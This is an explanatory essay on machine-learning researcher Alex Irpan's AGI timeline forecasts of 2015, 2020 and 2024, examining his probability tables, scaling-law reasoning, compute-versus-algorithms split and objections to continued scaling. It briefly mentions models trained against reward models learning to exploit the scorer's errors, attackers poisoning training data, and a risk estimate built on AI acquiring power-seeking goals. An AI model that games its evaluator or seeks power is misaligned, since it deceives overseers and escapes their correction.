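# Alex Irpan's AI timeline forecasts of 2020 and 2024

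## What did Irpan forecast in 2015, 2020 and 2024?

Alex Irpan is a machine-learning researcher who spent eight years on Google's robotics team. On his personal blog, Sorta Insightful, he has published two AI timelines, each giving his probabilities for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means roughly an AI that can do nearly all the work that people do for a living. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (August 2020), he compared new dates with a forecast he had made in 2015 and moved the likely arrival of AGI closer. In a January 2024 follow-up, he made the near-term dates earlier again and left the later ones unchanged.

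Irpan made the 2015 forecast as an undergraduate. According to the biography on his blog, he studied computer science at UC Berkeley, did research in its AI lab under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and graduated in 2016. He was unsure whether he wanted to keep doing research, so instead of starting a PhD he tried it for one more year in Google's AI residency, and then stayed at Google. He worked on getting robots to learn, either by imitating people or by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward signal. His blog's readers knew him mainly for a post about why deep reinforcement learning doesn't work, which is by far his most popular. He writes the blog for himself and not for Google. In mid-2024, half a year after the second post, Irpan (2024) announced that he had left robotics for the AI safety team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI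 laboratory.

### What counts as AGI

Irpan defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at "almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". He prefers this definition because it focuses on what would change society most, without specifying how to achieve it. A system could meet it without learning the way people do, and even if people disagree about whether it "understands" what it is doing.

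In the 2024 post Irpan added a clarification. AIs could reach the 95% by doing all the work of 95% of people, and they could equally reach it by doing 95% of everyone's work. Take a hundred people who each work forty hours a week, 4,000 hours in all. If AIs took over 95 of the jobs entirely, 200 hours of human work would remain, all of it in the hands of five people. If AIs took over 95% of every job, 200 hours would again remain, but everyone would keep two of them. Irpan would call either one AGI. (Counting in hours is a simplification. "Economically valuable" suggests weighing work by what it is worth, and he doesn't say how to do the weighing.)

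The definition also covers physical work, though Irpan spells this out only in an appendix to the 2024 post. An AI that could do every desk job but could not clean a hotel room or wire a house would not meet it. In August 2024 Irpan wrote that in any world with general robot agents, software-only agents will have started working earlier. His AGI dates should therefore be later than the dates he would pick for an AI that can do any job on a computer. He gives no dates for such an AI in either post.

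Irpan also doesn't think AI has to reach AGI before it can transform society. He borrows an argument from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that a lab with enough computing power to train a model also has enough to run a vast number of copies of it. The copies could beat human workers through numbers and ease of use, even if no single copy was better than a person. Irpan thought Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies was too high, but he accepted the core of the argument.

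### The dates

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not stated | 2050 | 2070 | 25 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not stated | 2045 | 2070 | 35 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 42 |

The percentages are cumulative. Irpan's 50% at 2045 means he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then, so 2045 is his median forecast. The 90% at 2070 includes the probabilities for earlier dates, and the remaining 10% covers both a later arrival and no arrival at all. Irpan wrote in 2020 that there is "a real possibility it's never viable".

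Irpan's three forecasts differ most in how they spread probability over time, which is hard to see from cumulative figures. Dividing the probability he places between two neighbouring dates by the number of years between them gives an average rate per year. In 2015 he gave AGI a 10% chance over the thirty years to 2045, or a third of a percentage point per year. He put another 40 points on the five years from 2045 to 2050, or 8 points a year, which is 24 times the earlier rate. The rate then dropped to 2 points a year until 2070.

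Irpan's 2015 forecast put a 40% probability on a single five-year window three decades away. It is hard to see what anyone could know that would justify this, and Irpan recalled in 2020 that in 2015 he had no idea how one would build AGI. He also came to see the forecast as unjustified, and called its spread of five years on one side of the median and twenty on the other "absurdly skewed".

The 2020 forecast has a lower, wider peak. It adds two thirds of a percentage point of probability a year until 2035, 4 points a year from 2035 to 2045, and 1.6 points a year from 2045 to 2070. The rate still jumps sixfold in 2035, and a commenter under the LessWrong link post for *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* found that "a bit weird" too.

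The hump was gone by 2024. Irpan described 2028 as "5ish years" away, so the first 10% averages about 2 percentage points a year. The next 15 points cover the seven years to 2035, a little over 2 a year, and the next 25 cover the ten years to 2045, or 2.5 a year. From 2045 to 2070 the rate is 1.6, as before. This is close to the forecast of someone who thinks AGI could come at almost any time in the next two decades, with no period much more likely than another.

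Under a flat forecast, the chance of AGI within the coming year still rises for as long as AGI hasn't arrived, because the same 2 or 2.5 points make up a larger share of the remaining probability. On the 2024 figures, that chance starts at about 2%. It rises to 3.3% (2.5 points out of the remaining 75) if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, and to nearly 5% if it still hasn't arrived just before 2045.

The next table compares the forecasts over the same periods, assuming that the probability is spread evenly between the dates Irpan named.

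| AGI arrives | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 3% | 40% | 25% |
| 2045 to 2050 | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| 2050 to 2070 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In 2020 Irpan said he was adjusting his estimates by only a few years, which is accurate for his median: it moved five years earlier, to 2045. The revision looks much larger if one compares the probabilities for a fixed year. Because his old forecast rose steeply around 2045, the five-year shift raised the chance of AGI by that year from 10% to 50%.

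### How much changed in 2024

The same problem is worse for the 2024 revision, because Irpan's median stayed at 2045 and a single date would not show the change. He moved 15 percentage points of probability from the decade between 2035 and 2045 to the years before 2035, and left his forecast from 2045 on unchanged.

To measure the change properly one has to allow for the time that had passed. In 2020 Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance over fifteen years. Spread evenly, this comes to about 5.3% for the eight years to 2028. Half of that, about 2.7%, belonged to the years from 2020 to 2024, and those years had gone by without AGI. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would strike out that 2.7% and scale up the rest so that the total is 100% again:

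(5.3 − 2.7) / (100 − 2.7) ≈ 2.7%

Carried forward to 2024, Irpan's 2020 forecast implied a roughly 3% chance of AGI by 2028 and about a 7.5% chance by 2035, down from the original 10%. In 2024 he put the chances at 10% and 25%, both more than three times as high.

The even spread is an assumption, and it probably overstates the chance the old forecast implied by 2028. Someone who expects a sharp rise in 2035 would presumably consider the years just before it likelier than the early 2020s. If the yearly chance instead climbed steadily from zero in 2020, the old forecast would have implied only about 2% by 2028, making the revision even larger.

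The same calculation gives a different result for the later dates. Adjusted for four years without AGI, Irpan's 2020 forecast of 50% by 2045 becomes 48.6%, and his 90% by 2070 becomes 89.7%. These differences are negligible for such round figures, so repeating 2045 and 2070 in 2024 was almost exactly the right adjustment for four years without AGI. Whatever Irpan had learned in between changed his odds for the years before 2035. He explained this by the success of scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. He reasoned that AGI could come fairly soon if scaling keeps working, but that the wait will be long if it stops.

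In August 2024, Irpan gave a 10% chance of AGI within five years. He placed himself between the general public, who expected AGI later than he did, and the people building the most advanced language models, who expected it sooner. He wrote that people had told him the figure was crazy "in both directions".

### Where the years came from

Irpan did not use a model to produce any of these years. In 2020 he warned that readers looking for an argument for the particular years, or for a shift of ten years instead of five or fifteen, would be disappointed: "Both are driven by a gut feeling." He wanted to explain how his thinking had changed, and he invited readers to decide for themselves how much to adjust in response. The dates look like rough estimates. Every date in the three forecasts ends in 0 or 5 except 2028, which he described as "5ish years".

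Irpan estimated the odds that AI will "wreck everything" at around 2%. He got there by considering in turn how likely transformative AI is by a given date, how likely it then is to develop goals, how likely those goals are to involve seeking power, and how likely it is to succeed. He doesn't describe a similar breakdown for his AGI dates. The yearly rates worked out above show the shape of each forecast, but they aren't precise enough to read much into the difference between 2 and 2.5 points a year.

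Irpan also has a short track record against which to check his intuition. On the day he published the first timelines post, Irpan (2020) also published a yearly review of the blog, in which he scored some predictions about his own writing. A year earlier he had given odds of 20%, 25%, 50% and 35% that he would write four particular posts by the end of 2019. He wrote none of them, and judged his calibration (how well stated odds match what happens) "awful". That seems too harsh. If the four were independent, the chance of missing all of them was 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.65, or about one in five. Four forecasts are too few to judge his calibration, and AGI will arrive at most once. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that will be only slight evidence against a forecast of 10%.

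Irpan published his 2020 post in August, a few weeks after people began sharing demonstrations of GPT-3, but he said he had already moved his AGI forecast closer before then. GPT-3 only prompted him to write down why. It was a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and it had learned by predicting the next piece of text. In one widely noticed demonstration, it wrote the code for a web page layout from a plain description. Irpan did count GPT-3's results among his reasons, but as a concrete example of two things he had already noticed, better research tools and better learning from unlabelled data.

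## Why did Irpan expect AGI sooner in 2020?

Irpan's first reason for revising his forecast was that he thought machine learning had surprised him more often than it should have over the previous five years. Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected, and deep reinforcement learning a little faster. Transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to do another, had improved more slowly than he expected. Being wrong so often in both directions meant he had been too confident, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.

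Surprise alone is a reason to widen a forecast at both ends. Irpan widened his by ten years, all at the early end, and left the 90% date at 2070, so he needed other reasons to think that AGI would come sooner.

### Better tools

One of those reasons came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay Irpan had put off reading for years. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. Without one, people hesitate. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley put groups of three students in a room that filled with smoke, and in five of the eight groups nobody reacted. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until the end. He also points out that experts have failed to foresee their own breakthroughs.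 In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Irpan didn't see a need to read Yudkowsky's essay because he already knew the Fermi story and agreed with a friend's summary. When he read it out of boredom, a different point changed his mind. Yudkowsky thinks researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with current tools. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because experts are hired to do things a student couldn't do in a week. He asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result has to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

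Irpan decided that he had made this mistake too, and that correcting it "deserved shaving off a few years". In his own field, robotics, he had seen better tools at work that other researchers had built. Robots that act on camera images need computer vision, and vision researchers had replaced hand-designed methods for picking out image features with neural networks that learn the features themselves.

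He also thought that such improvements multiply. Ten separate improvements of 26% each would give about a tenfold gain (1.26^10 ≈ 10.1), compared with 3.6 times if they only added up. Ten experts with different skills may find ten small improvements much more easily than anyone finds a single tenfold breakthrough.

In practice, the gains can overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed the design of small language models one component at a time and measured how much computing power each change saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the changes in one model saved a factor of 7.9, about two-thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. With the same shortfall, Irpan's ten improvements would produce a 4.7-fold gain instead of a tenfold one, and he would need fifteen of them to reach tenfold. Irpan's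 tools probably overlap less than this, because coding libraries, debugging and data management save effort at different stages of the work.

The argument about tools also applies only to people who base their forecasts on how hard progress is now. Anyone who extrapolates from the past rate of progress has already accounted for better tools, because improvements in tools contributed to that rate.

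### The labelling problem

Irpan started in machine learning around 2015, when most of its successes came from supervised learning. In supervised learning, people attach the right answer to every training example, such as the name of the object in a photograph. He concluded that labelling would hold the field back, because producing ten times as many labels takes ten times as many people, while a model ten times larger is easy to define and, though harder to train, doesn't need ten times as many people. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the need for human work, because somebody still has to check that the model is doing the task and not just exploiting a flaw in the reward.

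How serious this is depends on how much more data a larger model needs. Irpan looked for the answer in two papers on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and are fitted to experimental results. The two papers seemed to contradict each other.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on larger and larger portions of a dataset and searched for the model size that worked best on each portion. The best size grew more slowly than the data:

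model size ∝ (amount of data)^β

Hestness and colleagues found β = 0.573 for image classification. Irpan inverted the formula, so that a model ten times larger corresponds to 10^(1/0.573), or about 56, times as many images. For language he used β = 0.72, which gives about 25 times as much text. In the paper's text, 0.72 is an estimate for two language programs from 2001. For the language networks that Hestness and colleagues trained, β ranged from 0.69 to 0.92, which gives between 28 and 12 times as much text.

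*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found instead that data can grow more slowly than the model, in proportion to model size to the power 0.74. A model ten times larger then needs 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times the data. Irpan's post gives this figure as 4 and doesn't show how he got it.

He attributed the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues assuming a fixed compute budget, whereas Hestness's group had trained their models until they stopped improving. This is wrong about the 0.74 exponent, which comes from a separate analysis of overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new text. Kaplan's group trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes, stopped each run when its error on new text stopped falling, and worked out how much data would keep overfitting negligible. They warned that following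 this rule is not usually the most efficient use of compute.

They also studied fixed compute budgets, where the data requirement is much smaller. With ten times the compute, they found it best to make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. By the same formulas, a model ten times larger needs about 23 times the compute and 2.3 times the data.

| Result | What the researchers asked | Data for a model 10 times larger |
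|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, images | Which model size works best with this much data? | 56 times |
| Hestness and colleagues, language (β = 0.72) | The same | 25 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting | How much data does a model of this size need to avoid overfitting? | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, fixed compute | How should one divide a compute budget between model size and data? | 2.3 times |

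So Irpan gave the right explanation for the wrong number. Kaplan's group noticed the clash with the earlier paper too, but did not explain it. A likely cause is that the two groups asked different questions. Hestness's group also removed some of the standard protections against overfitting from their models, while Kaplan's group kept one in, and a protected model can be large for its dataset without doing much worse. (The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 later put the best increase at ten times the data for ten times the model.)

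Estimates of how much more data a larger model needs vary widely. GPT-3 is about 117 times the size of GPT-2. Kaplan's estimate, in which data grows as model size to the power 0.74, implies that a step of that size needs 34 times the data. Hestness's estimate for language, in which model size grows as data to the power 0.72, implies about 740 times. Irpan accepted the lower estimate "to be generous" and still thought that would be a lot of data for people to label.

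But GPT-3 needed no such labels. In unsupervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text, and each prediction could be compared with the text that actually followed. Most of that text came from the web, and nobody had to check every sentence. Irpan was also impressed by several 2020 papers on learning from unlabelled images. He still thought a labelled example was worth more than an unlabelled one, but one can collect far more unlabelled examples for the same effort.

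Irpan wrote that unsupervised learning was "Definitely not. 100% not" good enough already, but that it was closer than he had expected. It also solves only part of the problem he had described. A model can learn to predict text without a human judging its output, but a person may still have to check whether the model has done what someone wanted.

### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 surprised Irpan with how many different tasks it could do when a user phrased them as text for it to continue. Its training had compressed a huge body of text into a much smaller set of parameters, and nobody had trained it separately for most of those tasks.

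Irpan was most interested in the demonstrations of GPT-3 writing code. He thought that if its coding became five times better, it could make ordinary programming much more productive, even if people still had to design and debug the systems. He compared GPT-3 to the search engines of the 1990s, which were poor by later standards but still worth learning to use.

Code generation could also help AI research. Researchers already had programs that searched automatically for better network designs or training settings, but the programs could only try options that a person had already thought of and coded. Irpan had made the same criticism of OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The robot learned from simulations with many random variations, and in his view OpenAI's researchers had spent a year learning which variations to include. If a model could write the code for a new variation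 as soon as someone thought of it, these methods would become more promising.

Irpan also described GPT-3's limits. It could take in only a fixed length of text at a time, and it could learn only what predicting text taught it. Users had to find the right wording to draw out what it had learned. He thought it had no intent or agency, and that changing its training to add them would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds", a judgment he revised in 2024.

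GPT-3 prompted Irpan to write the post but was not why he changed his forecast. He wrote that GPT-3 alone was no reason to radically change his mind about what was possible.

### A larger role for compute

Compute mattered more to Irpan's 2020 forecast than its place near the end of his post suggests. Irpan (2024) recalled that he had expected AGI sooner mainly because the scaling hypothesis had begun to look credible. This is the view that scaling up current kinds of model is enough to reach AGI.

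In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. Models then seemed to lack several things that general intelligence needs, and he doubted that more compute would supply them. By 2020 he had changed his estimate to 65% compute and 35% algorithms. He suspected that much human-like learning might appear in larger models. He also suspected that people overrate how intelligent and intentional their own behaviour is, which would make the standard for AI to meet lower than they think.

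This would bring AGI closer because he expected compute to grow faster than the supply of ideas. New ideas depend on the number of machine-learning researchers and how fast that number grows. Worldwide consumer demand pays for better hardware, and Irpan considered it "a much stronger force". A LessWrong commenter on the post thought someone who gave compute 65% should have given AGI by 2035 more than a 10% chance.

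Compute did grow very fast, though consumer demand for better chips explains only a small part of that growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning. At that rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. Moore's law, under which chips double in power roughly every two years, gives a factor of 32 over the same period. The rest must have come largely from developers using many more chips, running them for longer and choosing chips better suited to the work. That takes money, which Irpan discussed later in his post.

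His percentages are fairly close to later measurements. Ho and colleagues compared over 200 language models and estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, this was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 22,000, while compute itself grew a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. A second method, which averages how much each factor would contribute in different combinations, put compute's share between 60% and 95%.

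An even split between compute and algorithms was a reasonable guess for 2015, when work on images dominated the field. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the two had been about equally important for image classification, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more later. For recent models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times. Those rates imply that compute's share is between 47% and 70%.

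These measurements don't show that 65% was right, because they cover only past progress at predicting text or classifying images. Irpan was guessing about all the progress needed for AGI, most of which may depend on something else.

He had also called the split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this interaction is large. They compared the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with the LSTM, an older kind of language network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they attribute 88% of the algorithmic gains they could account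 for (again on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose value depends on scale: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. There is no single correct way to divide such gains between ideas and compute, so there is no single correct percentage split.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of an extreme case, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Capability equals A × T until A reaches T, after which raising A adds nothing unless T grows too. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 leaves it at 10,000. The appendix also mentions another possible reason for the pattern in the data. Because compute was growing, researchers may have developed ideas that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might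 look for other kinds of idea.

Although he gave compute more weight, Irpan rejected the common method of estimating the human brain's computing power, extending the hardware trend until it reaches that level, and predicting AGI for that date. He wrote that such arguments oversimplify the discussion and that he didn't want to go into his reasons. One objection follows from his own split between compute and algorithms. If 35% of the progress has to come from better algorithms, a computer as powerful as a brain is not enough, and the hardware trend can't be used to predict when the algorithms will be ready.

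Irpan relied instead on his view that existing models had room to grow. Performance had kept improving over the hundredfold increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and he would not find it strange if it kept improving over another hundredfold increase. He knew of one warning sign, which was that Kaplan and colleagues had found that two of their formulas conflict at around a trillion parameters, roughly six times the size of GPT-3, though they thought the true point could be ten times higher or lower. Beyond that point, the formula based on compute predicts a smaller error than the formula based on data allows.

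Irpan took this to mean that larger models would keep improving, but at a different rate. On the paper's figures, each tenfold increase in compute would then reduce the error by about 7% instead of 11%. But Kaplan's group also conjectured that at this point a model would have learned all the reliable information in text, and progress would level off. Irpan's partial answer was to add other kinds of data. OpenAI had already used large Transformers to generate music and images. Specialised models did both better, but he was impressed that one design could handle such different material.

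### Trying hard to say no

To test his own scepticism, Irpan tried an exercise he called "Trying Hard To Say No". He assumed that AGI was possible soon, worked out the most plausible way it could happen, and then asked how believable that story was. He thought this was more useful than listing reasons why AGI can't happen, because there are always plenty of those.

Irpan reasoned that if AGI came soon, the field would not have time to replace its methods, so AGI would have to come from scaling up existing models, which someone would have to fund. In his scenario, a company builds a tool on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and businesses pay for it because it makes people much more productive. Once revenue exceeds the cost of training and running the model, the company can buy more hardware and train a larger model. The company also has to buy enough hardware to meet peak demand, and its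 researchers can use the spare capacity the rest of the time.

The tool also speeds up research directly. Irpan guessed that coding twice as fast would mean about 1.5 times as much research output, which is correct if coding takes two-thirds of a researcher's time. As larger models keep doing better, researchers in different fields adopt the same few methods and can share what they learn. Eventually one model handles text, images and sound so well that nobody wants to train anything from scratch.

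Part of this had already happened at Google. In 2013 the company realised that growing demand for neural networks might force it to double its number of data centres, so designing its own neural network chip became urgent. By 2020 the chip was in its third generation. Irpan therefore considered growing demand for hardware the most believable part of the story.

Irpan judged the story as a whole unlikely because so much had to go right. Learning from several kinds of data at once had to work. New abilities had to keep appearing with scale, since researchers would spend most of their time on scaling and little on other ideas. Hardware had to keep getting more efficient, and there had to be enough clean energy to run it. He gave no odds for these steps, but five independent steps with a 70% chance each would all succeed only 17% of the time. That figure is probably too low for his story, because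 success at one step makes others more likely. For example, a product that makes money makes the next round of hardware more likely. By 2024 he thought the things he had considered unlikely had come true.

The story also ends before reaching AGI as Irpan defines it. Its final model is good at language, speech and vision, and he argued that the senses it still lacks, such as touch, were probably not limiting intelligence. But the physical work in his definition would also require a capable robot body and the skill to control it, and the story includes neither.

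Irpan's biggest worry was that unsupervised learning might be much harder outside language. In 2015 it had produced useful representations of words but "nothing great for images". Language may suit unsupervised learning unusually well, because people build sentences by recombining parts in regular ways. In that case, GPT-3 was weak evidence of how soon models would learn as well from video or sound, and he would be "paying too much attention to the successes". Because of this worry and the slow progress of transfer learning, he moved his dates by only a few years.

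## Why did the 2024 post change only the near-term odds?

By January 2024 Irpan had far fewer doubts about scaling, and he built his new post around two hypotheses. The first, the scaling hypothesis, is that larger models will solve most of the problems that look hard today, and that engineers will find ways to build them fairly soon. The second is that scaling matters a great deal but won't reach AGI without ideas that are far from current methods and will take a long time to find. Irpan thought the evidence so far favoured the first. He moved only the near-term dates mainly because he expected AGI fairly soon if scaling continued, but thought "it'll take a while" if it stopped.

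He also changed his split between compute and ideas again, from 65% compute in 2020 to about 80%. He still thought some ideas had been very influential, such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But researchers had begun using language models to search for better prompts, so he suspected even this kind of idea might soon come from machines.

### What he had got right and wrong

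Irpan judged that his 2020 post was right about the importance of scale, writing "I totally called it." His main mistake was expecting that it would be very hard to give a model like GPT-3 intent. OpenAI got its models to do what users asked without changing the training objective. It fine-tuned them (trained them further) on instructions paired with good responses, still by predicting the next piece of text. Irpan concluded that pretending to follow someone's intent is close enough to following it.

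His evidence was a chart from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions. On his reading, a fine-tuned model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 outperformed GPT-3 without fine-tuning. He left out the chart's results for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers, so in his comparison the whole gain comes from training on example responses. He thought this finding was basically what made ChatGPT possible with the compute available at the time.

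Irpan's 2020 claim was about intent "or agency", and the correction covers only intent. Following an instruction is easier than pursuing a goal over many steps. As late as August 2024, Irpan wrote that software agents had started to appear on the horizon.

Irpan was cautious in 2020 partly because transfer learning was progressing slowly, but by 2024 that reason no longer applied. Researchers used to get excited when training on five tasks sped up learning on a sixth. Large models trained on web text could now do many tasks they had not been trained on, and as far as he knew, nobody used the specialised transfer methods any more.

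He had also called it unlikely that an AI product would pay for its own improvement. After ChatGPT, he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true", which is a slight overstatement. The tool in his 2020 scenario made people hugely more productive and earned more than it cost. He said ChatGPT was not a huge productivity booster, and he guessed that most AI services could make a profit but were running at a loss to grow. Microsoft was reportedly losing $20 per user on its Copilot assistant, while the founder of the image generator Midjourney said his company was already profitable. Products were attracting money for larger models, as Irpan had imagined, but much of it came from investors who expected revenue later, and such funding can fall faster than income from customers.

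### A new scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute on a larger model, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a scaling law, known as Chinchilla, under which model size and training data should grow in the same proportion. A developer with a hundred times more compute should therefore increase each about tenfold. The resulting model is much smaller than under the earlier law, so it is cheaper to run and answers faster.

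Irpan pointed out that a company may want to train an even smaller model for longer. The Chinchilla calculation assumes that a developer trains a model and then runs it once on a test. A company whose model answers millions of questions can save money with a smaller model, because it pays for the extra training once and saves on every answer. He thought the main benefit of a smaller model was speed. Google had found in the early 2010s that people use a slow search engine less, even when its results are worth the wait, and he expected the same of AI products.

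Irpan guessed that the Chinchilla scaling law had made little difference to what models could do, and so had hardly affected his timelines. He admitted he hadn't seen the numbers, since the leading labs now treated their scaling laws as trade secrets. He reasoned that compute and data are the bottlenecks, and that models had become only slightly more efficient if one controls for both. This comparison can't detect Chinchilla's benefit, which comes from spending the same compute on a smaller model and more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data, so holding compute and data fixed also fixes the model size.

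Irpan may still have been right about timelines, because one such gain need not change a forecast that already assumes steady improvement in algorithms. But Chinchilla also made data a tighter constraint, because developers run out of text sooner if data has to grow as fast as the model.

### Turning compute into data

Data was the obstacle that worried Irpan most. He assumed hardware would keep improving but said he knew too little about it to discuss it. Labs were already trying to train on the whole public internet, so they were competing for data that others didn't have. For example, Adobe advertised for 500 to 1,000 photographs of bananas in real-life situations, and Anthropic had a team devoted to acquiring and understanding data.

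Buying more data this way could not meet the growing need for it, because error falls as a power law in the amount of data. If ten times the data cuts the error by a fifth, for example, cutting it by another fifth takes another tenfold increase. Unsupervised learning had got around the shortage of labels, but now the text itself was running short.

Irpan hoped that models could generate the training data themselves. OpenAI had once done this in games through self-play, in which an AI plays against copies of itself and learns from the results, so more compute produces more training data. But he also remembered that self-play had worked only in game-like settings with at most a few hundred different entities. Researchers had to be able to restart quickly and run faster than real time, and they needed a true score that was neither too easy nor too hard to raise.

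For a language model, the conversation would replace the game, the model's text would replace the moves, and the score would come from a reward model (a network trained to score answers). Irpan had some evidence that model output was becoming good enough to learn from. An early study of GPT-4 had found its labels about as accurate as those of paid crowdworkers, and Anthropic was training models on feedback from other models. In one of his first papers, he had used generated images to help train robots when real images were scarce. He expected synthetic data to work, though he was unsure when. Once it did, people would supply feedback only to start a new use or spot-check the results, and progress would depend almost entirely on compute.

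The comparison with games fails on one of the conditions Irpan listed, because a game has a true score and a reward model only estimates what people want. A language model trained hard against a reward model can learn to exploit its errors. Irpan warned in December 2024 that reinforcement learning and search are especially prone to learning the wrong goal and finding flaws in whatever evaluates them. Mathematics and programming are more promising than open conversation because a computer can often check the answer.

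Search, in which a model explores many possibilities before choosing one, is another way to improve its output. In December 2014 DeepMind reported that a neural network could evaluate Go moves well, and within a year it had added search and built AlphaGo. Irpan considered search one of the most reliable ideas in machine learning, but one that needs a lot of computing power. For each board game, DeepMind's later system MuZero used 16 of Google's AI chips for training and 1,000 for self-play. Irpan wasn't sure that language models were good enough yet to guide a search. If they were, developers could train a model on the answers it had found by searching, so that it could later produce them without a search.

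Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. People preferred it to the company's GPT-4o for programming and mathematical calculation, but not for simple text editing. Irpan saw o1 as a new way to use compute. He recalled a paper by Andy Jones on the board game Hex, in which a program could make up for having a tenth of the training by using fifteen times more compute while playing. Because training costs far more than a single use, he compared the choice to spending a million dollars on training or one extra cent per answer.

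At a hundred million answers, though, the extra cents also add up to a million dollars. The exchange therefore suits hard questions that people ask rarely and value highly, such as research problems, better than it suits a popular chatbot. Irpan suspected that the exchange rate was several orders of magnitude worse outside games, but he thought the rate in Hex was so favorable that researchers should at least check. If the exchange holds up even partly, scaling can continue for a while after good training data runs short, which supports his decision to raise the near-term odds. He gave no new AGI dates in the o1 post.

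### Reasons scaling might stop

Nearly everyone who read a draft of the January post gave Irpan a different reason why progress might slow. He answered four of these reasons in an appendix.

Some worried that AI-written text was polluting the web and that attackers could plant bad data in training sets. Irpan thought this would matter in the short term, then fade once models could learn from filtered AI text. That answer assumes that synthetic data will work, which is the point in doubt, and he acknowledged that his whole view relied heavily on it. He was more concerned about testing, because nobody can be sure what a high score means if test questions leak into the training data. But his own field had made progress since 2016 despite expensive, poor benchmarks, so he expected the problem to be only an annoyance.

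Another objection was that recent progress had used up an overhang, a stock of known ideas that nobody had yet combined. Progress is unusually fast while researchers work through the stock, so anyone who extrapolates from that period will expect too much. Irpan agreed that the overhang was smaller in 2024 than in 2020. He replied that there are always important combinations nobody has tried, and that the objection doesn't help to predict when the next burst of progress will come. This is true, but it also means we can't be confident that the burst will come soon, so his reply supports a forecast with a wide range of dates more than an early one.

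Scaling might also become too difficult. Meta published a log of its troubles training OPT, a large language model that fell short of expectations. They included numerical overflows over Thanksgiving and strange spikes that the team traced to an accidental software update. Labs mostly learn to avoid such failures through experience. Irpan didn't expect the difficulties to become insurmountable, and cited the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as large efforts that had scaled up successfully, but he conceded that he had no specific argument. His examples are also a biased sample, since both projects are famous because they succeeded.

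The lack of physical data is the most serious of the four objections for a forecast of AGI as Irpan defines it, because his definition includes physical work and most training data contains none. He thought intelligence didn't depend on physical experience, but that doing real jobs well probably did. He again suggested generating the missing data with models, alongside efforts to collect more from real robots, including AutoRT, a project he had helped lead.

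Robotics gave Irpan little support. In August 2024 he wrote that imitation learning, which was easier to debug and showed results earlier, had mostly replaced reinforcement learning in the field. Robots that learn by imitation need demonstrations, usually from people, so physical data still depended on human effort, while he hoped text data soon would not.

### Does the unchanged median follow?

A calculation can test Irpan's reason for not changing his later dates. The figures below for the two hypotheses are made up for illustration and are not Irpan's. The totals combine them, giving the scaling hypothesis a weight of either 30% or 50%.

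| AGI by | If scaling is enough | If new ideas are needed | Total, 30% weight on scaling | Total, 50% weight on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 1.4% | 10% | 16% |
| 2035 | 75% | 3.6% | 25% | 39% |
| 2045 | 95% | 31% | 50% | 63% |

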